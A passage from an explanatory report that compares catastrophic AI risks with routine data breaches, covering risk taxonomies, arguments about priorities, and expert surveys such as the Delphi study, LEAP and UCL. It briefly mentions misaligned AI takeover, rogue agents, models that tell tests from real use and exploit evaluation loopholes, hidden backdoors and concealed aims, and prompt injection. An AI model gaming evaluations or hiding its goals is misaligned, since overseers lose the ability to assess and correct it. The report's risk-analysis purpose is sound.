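| System that escapes control | rogue AIs | malfunctions | loss of control |
| Mass unemployment | AI race | systemic risks | not among the four |
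| Accidental leak of a model | organisational risks | not among the eight | not among the four |

Some of these differences arise because Hendrycks and colleagues sort by cause and the Commission sorts by outcome. A race does no damage by itself, but Hendrycks and colleagues describe how one could lead a company to spend less on information security, after which its model leaks and a malicious user gets hold of it. Three of their four categories would have contributed to the resulting attack, so it makes little sense to ask which of the three ranks highest.

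Bengio and colleagues use "systemic risk" to mean a risk that comes from the widespread use of AI across society, while EU law uses it to mean a risk of large-scale harm from the most capable models. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, reviewed more than a dozen lists of risk categories and found the choice of categories fairly subjective.

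Asking experts directly gives a clearer ranking. *Big Picture AI Safety* reports interviews with 17 AI safety experts between March 2023 and February 2024. The disaster they described most often was a takeover by a misaligned AI system, one whose goals differ from those its makers intended. Seven accepted this story at least in part, two rejected it, and the other eight may not have raised it. Everyone in the sample already took existential risk from AI at least somewhat seriously.

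*Alignment is not all you need*, a post on the forum LessWrong, sets out one line of reasoning that leads to the same order: better systems will make fewer mistakes, existing defences can deal with most misuse, and nobody is sure how to solve misalignment. This reasoning ranks threats by how hard they are to solve, not by how much harm they would do.

### What moves a threat up the list

Writers on catastrophic risk mostly rank threats by five criteria: the scale of the harm, whether anyone can reverse it, how fast it arrives, how many people are exposed to it, and how little others are doing about it. The Commission's document includes versions of the first four.

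In Times Higher Education's *Focus on existential threats, philosopher tells researchers*, the philosopher Toby Ord argues that extinction would be far worse than a disaster that kills 99% of people. He reasons that losing the last 1% would also mean losing the trillions of people who could have lived later.

Speed matters because a harm can spread faster than people can respond. Hendrycks and colleagues cite the omicron variant of COVID-19, which had infected a quarter of the United States and half of Europe 100 days after scientists detected and sequenced it. Irreversibility covers permanent damage, and the Commission's version also includes damage that takes extraordinary effort to repair.

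The risk depends on how many people are able to cause the harm as well as how many are exposed to it. Hendrycks and colleagues cite an estimate that 30,000 people have the talent, training and access to create new pathogens. They argue that the chance of an engineered pandemic is proportional to that number, and that AI could raise it by orders of magnitude. If each of the 30,000 had a one-in-100-million chance of releasing a pathogen in a given year, the total chance would be about 0.03% a year. With 100 times as many capable people, it would be about 3%.

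The argument is weakest in assuming that newcomers would be as capable and as dangerous as the existing experts. Someone who learns from a chatbot would still need a laboratory, and Bengio and colleagues say it remains difficult to assess how much material barriers still limit people.

On neglect, Ord told Times Higher Education that only a fraction of the huge amount of research on climate change examines the worst outcomes. Hendrycks and colleagues made a similar point about AI in 2023, when about 2% of papers at the top machine learning venues were relevant to safety. That figure is old and counts all safety research, so it is a poor measure of current work on preventing catastrophes.

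The Commission does not say how much weight each of its criteria should get. A slow loss of jobs could affect more people than a pandemic and still be easier to correct, so a company could defend ranking either one first.

### The argument for putting rare disasters first

Put together, the case for giving rare disasters priority over routine breaches runs roughly as follows:

1. Some AI-related disasters could do vastly more harm than any breach.
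2. Nobody can learn from a disaster that society never recovers from.
3. Markets and law already push firms to prevent ordinary breaches.
4. The probability of disaster is not negligible.
5. Extra effort therefore does more good when it goes towards preventing disasters.

Each step has serious critics, and some of them do more damage than others.

### How large the harm could be

The claim about scale is the easiest to defend, because no breach of customer records could do as much harm as a pandemic. COVID-19 killed millions of people, and Hendrycks and colleagues argue that engineered pathogens could be deadlier than natural ones. They also cite a 2022 experiment in which researchers changed a drug-discovery AI system so that it selected for toxicity instead of against it. Within six hours it generated 40,000 candidate chemical weapons, though turning a candidate on a computer into a working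 weapon would take much more work.

The main objection concerns extinction. Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues, in *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, point out that one species usually wipes out another by competing with it for resources, hunting it or changing its environment. They think none of these applies to current AI, since people supply its energy, chips and data centres, and a superintelligent system would presumably want to keep its suppliers alive.

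But Richards and colleagues accept that flawed AI could contribute to the deaths of millions, for example if a government built it into a nuclear strike system. Their objection therefore does not refute the argument when applied to disasters of that size.

Critics compare the case for prioritising extinction to Pascal's wager, the argument that any chance of eternal damnation is reason enough to believe in God. If a harm is infinite, even the smallest probability of it outweighs everything else. This is a fair criticism of arguments that rely on infinite harms, but a finite harm can be outweighed if its probability is low enough. A one-in-a-billion annual chance of losing $100 trillion has an expected cost of $100,000 a year, the same as a single firm's 2% annual chance of a $5 million leak.

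Counting Ord's trillions of future people gives even a tiny chance of extinction a large expected toll. A one-in-a-billion chance of losing a trillion future lives is an expected loss of 1,000 lives. Someone who counts those lives fully will put extinction near the top at almost any probability, but someone who counts only people alive today may not. Better evidence about AI wouldn't settle that disagreement, because it is about how much future lives count.

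### Whether warnings would come first

A retailer that suffers a data leak can find the cause and fix it. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that this approach fails for harms that may be irreparable by the time they appear, so prevention has to come first. They add that waiting is expensive even when it doesn't lead to disaster. In a report for the US Department of Defense, Frola and Miller found that about 75% of the decisions most critical to a system's safety are made early in its development.

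Richards and colleagues reply that there would be plenty of warning. Before AI could do without people, somebody would have to automate mining, shipping, power stations, chip factories and data centre construction. Each step would take years and give people a chance to intervene. Smaller accidents could also show regulators what to fix before anything worse happened.

This argument is good for a superintelligent system that no longer needs humans, but much weaker for an engineered pandemic, which requires no automated economy and might give no warning before the first infections. Bengio and colleagues report that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so testing before release could also miss dangerous capabilities.

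People can also see a warning and do little about it. David Krueger, one of the researchers in *Big Picture AI Safety*, pointed to climate change, where decades of scientific consensus have not produced effective coordinated action.

Governments that act too soon may entrench measures that don't work, but waiting may leave people exposed. Bengio and colleagues call this the "evidence dilemma". The Commission leans towards acting early. In its document, it invokes the precautionary principle for risks that science can't yet assess fully, and tells companies to consider current trends in AI development when they identify risks.

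### Whether firms already prevent ordinary breaches

The weakest part of the argument is the claim that markets and law take care of routine breaches. Few of the organisations that PwC surveyed had fully implemented all the data protections it asked about. This may be partly because much of the harm from a breach falls on people who took no part in the activity that caused it, which Chin calls "external reach".

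Suppose a retailer has a 2% chance each year of a leak that would cost it $5 million and its customers another $5 million. A safeguard that halves the chance costs $70,000 a year. The retailer doesn't buy it, because it would save the retailer an average of only $50,000 a year, although it would save the retailer and its customers $100,000 combined.

Defenders of the priority argument can answer that the same problem is much worse for disasters. Suppose an AI developer is worth $1 billion, and there is a 1% chance each year that attackers will use its model to cause an outage costing $100 billion. A safeguard that halves that chance prevents $500 million in expected losses a year. But the developer can't lose more than it owns, so the safeguard is worth at most $5 million a year to its shareholders. The developer would bear only 1% of the outage's cost, compared with the 50% of the leak's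 cost that the retailer bears.

This reply still supports a more modest claim, that markets neglect disasters more than they neglect breaches. It also suggests a limit to strict legal liability, a popular remedy that CAIS recommends. Strict liability would make developers pay for harm even when they had not been careless. That would help the retailer's customers a good deal, but a bankrupt developer can't compensate the victims of a $100 billion outage.

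Competition widens the gap. Bengio and colleagues write that the pace of AI development can create pressure to put speed ahead of risk management. Still, disasters are less neglected than when Hendrycks and colleagues wrote. Twelve companies published or updated frontier safety frameworks in 2025, and a few jurisdictions have begun to turn such practices into law.

### Whether anyone can estimate the probability

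Ord puts the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next 100 years, from all causes, at one in six, according to a review of his book *The Precipice* in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews*. If that estimate is even roughly right, the risk is not negligible. The most damaging criticism of the whole argument is that nobody can know whether the estimate is even roughly right.

AI as Normal Technology's *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* makes this case in detail. An insurer estimates a driver's risk from the records of similar drivers, but there are no earlier cases of AI causing human extinction. Astronomers have never recorded a globally catastrophic asteroid impact either, but they can estimate how often large impacts should occur using physics and observations of thousands of small ones. No comparable evidence or theory connects today's AI incidents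 to extinction, so forecasters have to rely on judgement, and their estimates vary by orders of magnitude.

A good track record on other questions doesn't solve the problem. The essay describes two hypothetical forecasters who both know the true probability of every event. One always reports it, while the other never gives a figure below 1%, and so badly overstates the rarest risks. Using their scores to tell them apart would take on the order of a hundred million forecasts from each under one common scoring rule, and a trillion under another. These figures assume the two answer different questions, which adds a lot of noise. If they answered the same ones, something like 100,000 questions would probably be enough under the first rule, but nobody will ever answer that many.

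The essay also argues that the estimates are probably too high, because people who worry about AI are more likely to join the communities that make the forecasts. And a government that restricts what people can do, for instance by limiting the release of open models, owes them a better justification than a forecaster's hunch.

Aryeh Englander replied in a comment on the AI Snake Oil essay that if the forecasts are unreliable, critics can't be confident that the risk is tiny or that restrictions would make things worse. He did accept the essay's recommendation that governments adopt policies that are compatible with a range of risk estimates and helpful on balance.

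That seems right, but it removes much of the support for putting rare disasters first. In the earlier example, if the outage has a 1% chance of happening each year, its expected cost equals that of all the leaks together, but if the chance is one in a million, that cost equals only one firm's share of them. The essay's approach can justify cheap precautions that would be useful anyway, such as better monitoring for disease, but can't show that the outage should rank above the leaks.

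### Where extra effort does most good

A threat can deserve more money even if it isn't the larger one. Suppose leaks and the outage each have an expected cost of $1 billion a year. Firms spend $150 million a year to prevent leaks, everyone together spends $10 million a year to prevent the outage, and each doubling of spending cuts the remaining expected loss by 10%. Another $10 million would prevent about $10 million in expected losses if spent on leaks, or about $100 million if spent on the outage. Even if the outage were ten times less likely than people thought, the extra money would do about as much good preventing it as preventing leaks.

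The result depends heavily on assuming that extra spending works equally well in both cases. Companies know much more about preventing leaks than about preventing something that has never happened. If doubling the spending on the outage cut its expected cost by only 1%, the advantage would disappear. There may also be several disasters to prevent. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that aligning advanced AI with its makers' goals would still leave the risks of misuse, war and gradually accumulating harm.

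Richards and colleagues object that attention is limited, as money is. Governments pass only so many laws each year. A law that limits open models to prevent a rogue AI could also make AI companies less transparent and help monopolies. They note that countries spend relatively little on deflecting asteroids, because a strike is unlikely and other problems are more pressing.

Hendrycks and colleagues answer that people can work on present and catastrophic risks at once, as medical researchers work on several diseases. That is true, but it doesn't help decide who gets the next $10 million. More usefully, they argue that the two kinds of risk share causes, so some measures reduce both. They write that it makes no practical sense to ignore other risks when trying to reduce existential ones, and they recommend broad measures alongside research aimed at the worst cases. Their paper is one of the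 best-known catalogues of AI catastrophes, yet they don't claim that disasters should always come first.

### Ngo's challenge to misuse and misalignment

Most of these lists separate misuse, where people use AI to do harm, from misalignment, where a system does harm its makers never intended. Ngo (2024) proposed dropping the distinction in *Reframing AGI Threat Models*, a talk based on his research at OpenAI. His main reason is that AI systems are becoming agents. Someone who wants to misuse an agent will tell it to do something harmful by itself, and what follows may look much the same as if the agent had started unprompted.

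The defences overlap too, according to Ngo. A developer can use much of the same equipment to monitor dangerous users and dangerous models. Finding a backdoor, a hidden trigger planted in a model, is similar to finding out whether a model is concealing its own aims, because in both cases researchers are looking for inputs that would radically change the model's behaviour.

Ngo thinks it matters more for governments who is behind the threat. "Biological weapons" usually appears as a single entry under misuse. Keeping powerful models closed looks sensible if the danger comes from terrorists. But states will have the models anyway, so if the danger comes from them, open models might help everyone else defend themselves.

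Ngo would instead look for "misaligned coalitions", groups of humans and AIs that try to seize power illegitimately, and sort them by size. Small coalitions are a danger when AI is widely available, while large ones are a danger when a few organisations control it. The table uses made-up scores for expected harm to show how this approach could change a ranking.

| | Small actor | Large actor | Total |
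|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse | terrorists make a biological weapon: 4 | a state makes a biological weapon: 3 | 7 |
| Misalignment | a rogue agent runs on one server: 1 | rogue agents run throughout a military: 5 | 6 |
| Total | 5 | 8 | 13 |

The same four threats, with the same scores, rank differently depending on how they are grouped. On the usual division, misuse comes first by 7 to 6, and a government might respond by restricting public access to AI. On Ngo's division, large actors come first by 8 to 5, and the government might worry more about its own armed forces.

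Combining the categories can also hide an increase in one risk when another falls. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, argue that the risks of misalignment and misuse often trade off against each other. A well-aligned system does what its users want, which makes it more useful to those who want to do harm. They think many current alignment techniques plausibly increase the risk of catastrophic misuse. Suppose one such technique cut the score for rogue agents in the military from 5 to 3 and raised the score for a state's biological weapon from 3 to 5. The total for large actors would still be 8, so Ngo's ranking would not change.

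Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung do recommend some measures that fit his view, including good governance and control methods. But researchers still have to measure the two problems separately to find out whether a given technique helps with both or reduces one while making the other worse.

Ngo's coalitions also don't cover disasters in which nobody is trying to seize power. *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy*, which criticizes a similar distinction, argues that almost nobody wants to destroy the world, but many people will accept some risk of it for a large personal benefit. A company that cuts corners to beat a competitor fits that description. It belongs under the AI race in the list by Hendrycks and colleagues, but it isn't obviously a misaligned coalition.

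Ngo says that most technical and governance work can be done without knowing who is in charge. But under a California law, SB 53, whether a cyberattack counts as a catastrophic risk can depend on the answer.

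## What expert panels say when both kinds of threat are put on one scale

Leaks of customer records and pandemics rarely appear on the same list of threats, so researchers who want to compare the two kinds of threat directly have to ask the same people about both. Saeri and colleagues did this with their list of 24 AI risks. The organisers of the LEAP forecasting survey asked one group about cybercrime losses and mass death. A team at University College London (UCL) asked more than 4,000 AI researchers what worried them. The three sets of results conflict, partly because the teams asked very different questions.

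### How the Delphi study worked

In a Delphi study, experts answer a survey anonymously over several rounds, and between rounds they read one another's answers and reasons and may revise their own. Saeri and colleagues ran three rounds, in September, October and November 2025, and published the results in June 2026. The 272 experts came from 37 countries, and 214 of them finished all three rounds. Each expert needed at least two years in a relevant job or three substantial pieces of research on AI risk. Universities employed the largest group, and nine experts worked at frontier AI companies.

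MIT FutureTech, the lab behind the study, asked experts how likely each risk was to cause each of five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, between 2025 and 2030. For each risk, experts spread 100 points over the five levels, so 20 points on the top level meant a 20% chance of catastrophe. The top level covered more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable harm in any of eight other areas, such as privacy or democratic norms.

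Experts did this for two scenarios. In "business as usual", governments and organisations add no new safeguards against AI risks. In "pragmatic mitigations", they make cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks. Saeri and colleagues deliberately kept that description short, so different experts may have had quite different policies in mind.

Experts rated only the risks they said they knew about. The number who claimed expertise ranged from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for lack of transparency. In a separate question, all the experts saw the whole list and chose up to three risks that concerned them most.

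### One panel, three rankings

The table shows the five risks with the highest mean severity, plus the one closest to a routine breach.

| Risk | Mean severity (1 to 5) | Chance of catastrophe by 2030 (95% interval) | Chance with mitigations | Named as a top concern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% (16.9 to 26.4) | 12% | 21.6% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% (15.1 to 27.5) | 12% | 26.8% |
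| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% (12.0 to 21.6) | 7% | at most 21.6% |
| Power centralisation | 3.47 | 18.0% (12.1 to 24.8) | 11% | 23.5% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% (8.9 to 18.1) | 7% | at most 21.6% |
| AI security vulnerabilities and attacks | at most 3.44 | above 5% | 5% to 10% | at most 21.6% |

"Competitive dynamics" is the study's label for the AI race. "False information" covers errors that AI systems spread by accident, while deliberate propaganda has its own entry.

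Three risks tie for first place by mean severity. Dangerous capabilities narrowly lead the ranking by chance of catastrophe, and false information falls out of the top five. Misalignment (about 17%) and environmental harm (17%, according to PPC Land's *How AI could damage the planet and break society before 2030*) both rank above false information. Weapons and cyberattacks rank first among top concerns, followed by power centralisation and then disinformation and influence, at 22.1%. Loss of consensus reality, in which people no longer share a common set of facts, ties with dangerous capabilities at 21.6%. Neither of these two information risks is in the top five for severity.

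The first two rankings differ because a mean score can hide the worst outcomes. Here are two hypothetical risks with the same mean.

| | Negligible | Minor | Substantial | Severe | Catastrophic | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk A | 0% | 10% | 40% | 40% | 10% | 3.5 |
| Risk B | 5% | 15% | 25% | 35% | 20% | 3.5 |

Suppose a substantial harm costs $10 million, a severe one $1 billion and a catastrophic one $100 billion. Risk A then has an expected loss of about $10.4 billion and Risk B about $20.4 billion. The mean, like a company's risk matrix, treats each step up the scale as equal, but each step here multiplies the loss by 100. The chance of catastrophe is therefore a better guide than the mean for ranking risks by expected loss.

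The ranking by top concern also differs because it includes people who had not claimed expertise in the risk and because it let respondents weigh harms however they liked. Overreliance on AI came eighth among top concerns but 20th by severity. Saeri and colleagues suggest that experts may find some risks outside their field more salient, or may care about things the severity scale doesn't fully capture.

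The way the researchers divided up the list may also have affected the ranking. Experts who feared that AI would ruin public debate could choose false information, disinformation or loss of consensus reality, so their votes may have split three ways, while those who feared AI-enabled weapons had one obvious choice. No risk came close to a majority. If all the experts had picked three risks at random, each risk would have received about 12.5%, and the top risk received roughly twice that.

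These rankings are all imprecise. The top five mean scores differ by 0.05 on a five-point scale, and even the intervals for dangerous capabilities and false information overlap.

### Where AI security flaws rank

The entry for AI security vulnerabilities covers flaws in AI systems, the tools used to build them, and hardware that attackers exploit to reach data or make a system misbehave. Prompt injection against a company's mail assistant would fit here. Practitioners put this kind of threat first, but the Delphi panel placed it outside the top five for both severity and concern. A shortage of relevant experts doesn't explain the panel's ranking, since the study had 103 experts in AI security vulnerabilities, compared with 84 in weapons and cyberattacks.

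The gap between the two kinds of threat is smaller than the usual contrast between breaches and disasters suggests. The panel estimates that, with mitigations in place, dangerous capabilities have a 12% chance of causing a catastrophe and AI security vulnerabilities have at least a 5% chance, so the ratio is at most 2.4 to one. It would take about 20,000 breaches of average cost to reach $100 billion in losses, so the panel can't have been thinking mainly of ordinary breaches.

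This is probably due to the instructions, which required experts to consider all the harm that AI security flaws might do in five years, up to the collapse of infrastructure across a continent. A security chief deciding what to fix this year thinks mostly about the next breach, so the two could agree on all the facts and still rank AI security very differently.

AI security flaws are a greater concern for some organisations than the overall ranking suggests. The panel judged finance and insurance highly vulnerable to them. It considered companies that supply computing power and data fairly well insulated from most of the 24 risks, but not from this one.

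### What mitigations would change

Every risk became less severe in the scenario with mitigations, but the order changed. Competitive dynamics and environmental harm had been roughly level, but competitive dynamics fell by about 10 percentage points to 7%, while environmental harm fell by only about five, to 12%. Five risks stayed above 10%: dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, environmental harm, power centralisation, and inequality and unemployment.

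Experts' estimate for dangerous capabilities fell by more percentage points than their estimate for false information, but it started higher, and both fell by about 45% proportionally. The larger drop alone therefore doesn't justify putting more effort there. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell whether experts thought the larger risks were easier to reduce or simply had more room to lower their answers. They also didn't ask what any safeguard would cost, so the study alone isn't enough to decide where additional money would do the most good.

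### What the LEAP forecasters expect

LEAP is a survey of AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters, who have a measured record of accurate forecasts. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports its ninth wave, which ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026. For several questions, respondents gave one answer for slow AI progress up to 2030 and another for rapid progress. In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant, and in the rapid one, it can match or beat the best humans at both mental and physical work. The table gives the median expert's answers.

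| | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| Cybercrime losses reported to the FBI, 2026 | $25 billion | $31 billion |
| The same, 2028 | $35 billion | $50 billion |
| The same, 2031 | $46 billion | $70 billion |
| AI-related catastrophe that kills over 10% of humanity, by 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| The same, by 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| The same, by 2100 | 2% | 10% |

The experts expect reported losses, which were nearly $21 billion in 2025, to more than double by 2031 even if progress is slow. If progress is rapid, they expect losses in 2031 to be 52% higher than that. They also think rapid progress would make the catastrophe five times as likely by 2050 or 2100, and more than 12 times as likely by 2030, although from a very low base. Faster progress therefore shifts the balance of concern towards the catastrophe.

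By a rough calculation, a 1% chance of losing at least 800 million people by 2030 comes to at least 8 million expected deaths if progress is rapid. In the same scenario, a straight-line estimate for the missing years puts the cost of reported cybercrime from 2026 to 2030 at about $240 billion. The two expected losses are equal if each death is valued at about $30,000. If progress is slow, the expected losses are 640,000 deaths and about $170 billion, which are equal at roughly $270,000 per death.

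At the Delphi scale's $100,000 per death, the catastrophe ranks above cybercrime if progress is rapid and below it if progress is slow. At SB 53's $20 million per casualty, the catastrophe ranks first in both cases.

These calculations are crude. The loss figures miss much cybercrime that goes unreported but include much that would happen without AI, so they could be too low or too high as a measure of the AI threat. The result for slow progress also depends on a forecast of 0.08%, a probability too small to check against experience.

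The forecasters also considered a much smaller disaster, in which AI causes at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage. The median expert gave a 62% chance of such an event by the end of 2050, the median superforecaster 70%, and the median member of the public 35%. The causes they mentioned most often were errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure, and cyberattacks. Military systems came next, followed by transport accidents and the deliberate use of AI as a weapon. A familiar kind of failure could meet the 50-death threshold if it happened in a system that people's lives depend on.

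### Two panels that are hard to reconcile

LEAP's organisers also asked when the smaller disaster would happen, if it happens at all. Both experts and superforecasters gave a one-in-four chance that it would come by 2031. Multiplying the experts' two medians gives

0.62 × 0.25 ≈ 0.155

or roughly a 15% chance of such an event by 2031, from any AI cause. The Delphi experts gave a 21.5% chance of catastrophe by 2030 from dangerous capabilities alone. Their threshold for money was about the same, and their threshold for deaths was 20,000 times as high. A disaster that kills a million people also kills 50, so on deaths and money alone the Delphi figure ought to be the lower one.

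The 15% is rough because it is the product of two medians, and the forecasters who expect a disaster by 2050 may also be the ones who expect it early. Suppose three forecasters give 30%, 62% and 90% for the first question and 10%, 60% and 25% for the second. The medians are still 62% and 25%, but the forecasters' individual products are 3%, 37% and 22.5%, with a median of 22.5%. That would close the gap with the estimate for dangerous capabilities. Even then, it would be odd for one entry in a list of 24 to be as likely as a much milder event from any cause.

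The timing of the surveys doesn't help explain the gap. The LEAP forecasters answered about six months after the Delphi study ended, and by then Anthropic had voluntarily withheld its Mythos model. Some forecasters took this as evidence that dangerous capabilities had arrived, which should have raised their estimates.

### Why the Delphi figures are higher

One reason is that Saeri and colleagues report means, whereas LEAP's organisers report medians. If seven experts out of ten give a catastrophe a 10% chance and the other three give it 50%, the mean is 22% and the median is 10%. The Delphi experts disagreed most about the probability of catastrophe, where a few high answers can raise the mean.

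A risk can also reach the top level of the Delphi scale in many ways. The scale covers ten areas of harm, and MIT FutureTech says the researchers told experts to use the highest level that applied. If each area independently had a 2% chance of reaching "catastrophic", the chance that at least one would do so is 1 − 0.98^10, or about 18%. The areas are linked, so the actual effect would be smaller. A risk can also qualify without killing anyone, for example by leading to a total surveillance state or a worldwide breakdown of trust.

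These intangible harms could explain much of the figure for power centralisation or false information. They explain less of the figures for weapons and cyberattacks, which would mostly cause deaths, damage and financial loss. LEAP's forecasts also suggest a limit to this explanation. The median LEAP expert gave roughly a 25% chance that, with rapid AI progress, two of the eight democracies among the world's ten largest economies would turn authoritarian by 2040. The top level of the Delphi scale requires the collapse of democracy worldwide or permanent authoritarian rule, which is much worse and would have to happen ten years sooner.

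Another difference is that LEAP's organisers asked about an event, whereas Saeri and colleagues asked about harm over five years. A Delphi expert could therefore add up many small losses. One participant thought it would be a struggle to keep the cost of discrimination by AI systems below $20 billion a year, even with mitigations. That comes to $100 billion over five years, which meets the threshold for catastrophe without any event that a LEAP forecaster would count as a disaster. Saeri and colleagues originally set the threshold at $10 billion, but raised it after pilot tests because some risks already did more damage than that each year.

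These differences would push the Delphi figures up even if both panels held exactly the same beliefs. The remaining explanations concern the experts themselves.

Specialists may have overrated the risks in their own field, since people often specialise in a problem because they think it is serious. This is hard to test because nobody rated the severity of risks outside their own expertise. But the bias should affect all 24 risks, so it would raise the overall ratings more than it would change their order. The category of weapons and cyberattacks came near the top among specialists and first in the vote open to everyone, so its high rank doesn't depend on specialists alone.

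Self-selection is probably a larger problem. Saeri and colleagues could track the response rate for 826 of the people they invited, and only 20% of them completed the survey. Others volunteered through a public form or came through professional networks. Suppose those who answered gave dangerous capabilities a 21.5% chance of catastrophe on average, and the 80% who didn't answer would have said 10%. The average for everyone would then be about 12%. Nobody knows what the missing experts think, but a difference of that size could cut the headline figure by almost half.

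Poor calibration is even harder to rule out. The Delphi experts know a lot about AI risk, but they don't have track records as forecasters. Saeri and colleagues cite research in which specialists often gave much higher probabilities to extreme outcomes than superforecasters did. The format may also have encouraged high answers. An expert with no idea what would happen might spread the 100 points evenly, which would give catastrophe a 20% chance. The averages vary a good deal between risks, so the experts clearly didn't all do this, but anyone who wanted to answer 0.1% had to move far from an even split.

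LEAP's superforecasters gave the smaller disaster a higher probability than its experts did, which is some evidence that high risk estimates aren't due only to experts exaggerating. Experts may still exaggerate the risk of larger disasters, where past experience is less of a guide.

Finally, it is unclear how much of the harm the experts attributed to AI would happen anyway. When Slattery (2026), in *[New Paper] Prioritizing Risks from AI*, announced the study on an online forum, a reader, Vasco Grilo, asked how much the probabilities would change if they covered harm from all causes. He suggested that if they would not change much, AI might not have increased the risks, and might be associated with them only because people now use it for practically everything.

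Assuming rapid AI progress, the median expert on the LEAP panel gave a 15% chance that a catastrophe from any cause would kill more than a tenth of humanity by 2100, and a 10% chance that an AI-related one would. LEAP's organisers also calculated the share of each expert's total risk that was due to AI. The median share was 67% with rapid progress and about 30% with slow progress. Some forecasters with high shares argued that AI is becoming so entangled with every route to disaster that a catastrophe without it is hard to imagine, which is much the same as Grilo's worry. The difference between the slow and rapid scenarios is more informative, because it shows how much the experts think AI progress itself would add.

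### Whether to read the numbers as probabilities

Saeri and colleagues didn't ask for a joint probability, and they warn against calculating one from the Delphi results. Eighteen of the 24 risks had at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe with business as usual. If they were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe by 2030 would be at least 1 − 0.9^18, or 85%. But the outcomes are probably correlated, and the categories overlap, so one attack could count several times.

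Burnham, in *These are the most urgent AI risks, according to 272 experts*, quotes Slattery, one of the researchers, as saying that the team isn't claiming these things will definitely happen, and describing them as things "that experts think are worth paying attention to now". That is a sensible way to read the ranking, but it is harder to reconcile with the part of the paper that calls a 10% chance over five years "intolerable" by comparing it with the limits many regulators use, including those American engineers use for dams. The comparison works only if the figure is close to a real probability, but the paper says its figures summarise beliefs rather than calibrated frequencies.

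The study's ranking of risks is more reliable than its probability estimates. A bias that raised every estimate by half would leave the ranking unchanged, but would move many risks from below 10% to above it. Even the ranking is less reliable where intangible harms matter more for one risk than for another. The study is reasonable evidence that experts take AI-enabled weapons and dangerous capabilities more seriously than AI security flaws, but weak evidence that any of these risks has a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030.

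LEAP's forecasts have similar problems, but one forecast can soon be tested. The FBI's total for 2026 will show whether losses were closer to $25 billion or $31 billion. An accurate forecast of those losses would be weak evidence of the panel's skill at predicting the deaths of 800 million people, but it would be a better check than any the Delphi study offers before 2030.

### What 4,000 AI researchers worry about

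*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports the third survey, which the UCL team ran between 20 June and 22 July 2024. It involved far more people than the first two and used no probabilities. The team emailed 99,516 people who had recently posted AI papers online and analysed 4,260 responses, from about 4% of those invited. The response rate was 7.6% counting everyone who started the survey.

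Some 87% of the researchers thought that AI's benefits outweighed or balanced its risks, and 9% thought the risks were greater. The negative effects that the researchers most often chose from a list were disinformation, the use of data without consent, and cybercrime. A sample of the British public had chosen the same three in an earlier survey.

The UCL team also asked an open question: "What one thing most worries you about AI?" They sorted the 3,718 answers by hand into 51 categories, assigning up to three categories to each answer.

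| Worry | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| Malicious use | 10.6% |
| Misuse | 9.9% |
| Misinformation | 8.8% |
| Impact on jobs | 7.1% |
| Privacy | 4.0% |
| Alignment and control | 4.0% |
| Existential risk | 3.4% |
| Security | 1.2% |
| Fraud | 0.9% |

O'Donovan and colleagues treat the 3.4% for existential risk as a corrective to the attention it gets in public debate. The figure does show that extinction isn't the main worry of most AI researchers, but it doesn't show that they consider it unimportant. Security got only 1.2%, even though cybercrime had been among their top three choices when it was on a list. Researchers can consider a threat important when it is mentioned even if it isn't the first to come to mind.

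The categories make both figures hard to interpret. Someone worried about criminals using AI to break into hospitals might have written only "bad actors", which the team would have filed under malicious use. Karanam, who did most of the sorting, says that few people who worried about misuse described a specific case. She also says that the figure for existential risk leaves out a larger group who worried about controlling advanced AI. Adding alignment and control to existential risk gives at most 7.4%, about the same share as jobs.

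Researchers' concerns also varied with what they expected AI to be able to do. Among those who thought artificial general intelligence was inevitable, 5% worried most about existential risk or alignment, compared with 1% of those who thought it wasn't. The sceptics were five times as likely as the first group to worry about hype.

The survey contradicts the Delphi study less directly than its authors' comments might suggest. Answers about the greatest worry combine likelihood, severity and personal values, and nobody can separate them afterwards. A researcher could think that AI has a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe and still name unemployment as the greatest worry, because job losses seem almost certain. Another could name extinction while giving it a chance of one in a thousand, because so much would be at stake.

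The samples also differ. Saeri and colleagues looked for people who work on AI risk, while the UCL team wrote to AI researchers in general, most of whom study topics other than risk. The UCL answers are also the oldest of the three sets. Tech Brew's *AI researchers are split on how AI will impact society* (2025) notes that the team collected them before reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering, arrived, so the same researchers might well give a different list today.

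## How risk models turn an attack path into expected damage

When an expert gives an AI risk a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe, others cannot easily tell which part of that judgement to dispute. A risk model splits the judgement into smaller estimates, such as how many criminals will attempt an attack and how often they will succeed, and calculates the expected damage from them. People who disagree about the total can then look for the estimates they disagree on.

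SaferAI, an organisation that studies AI risk management, published one of the first detailed attempts in December 2025. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, set out a method meant for several kinds of AI risk, and Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, applied it to nine kinds of cyberattack. The equation resembles the one a company's security team might use for its annual loss, but it counts victims all over the world:

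expected damage per year = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per successful attack

### Choosing the attacks

Murray and colleagues defined each scenario by its attacker, its target and the type of attack. They kept combinations that were realistic, had been common in the past and seemed likely to benefit noticeably from AI, then dropped near-duplicates. They used five classes of attacker that RAND, an American research organisation, had drawn up for hacking operations.

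| RAND class | Typical attacker | Attacks that SaferAI modelled |
|---|---|---|
| OC1 | an amateur with a few days and up to $1,000 | phishing that diverts a company's payments |
| OC2 | one to three people with about $10,000 | data theft with bought passwords; theft of passwords for resale |
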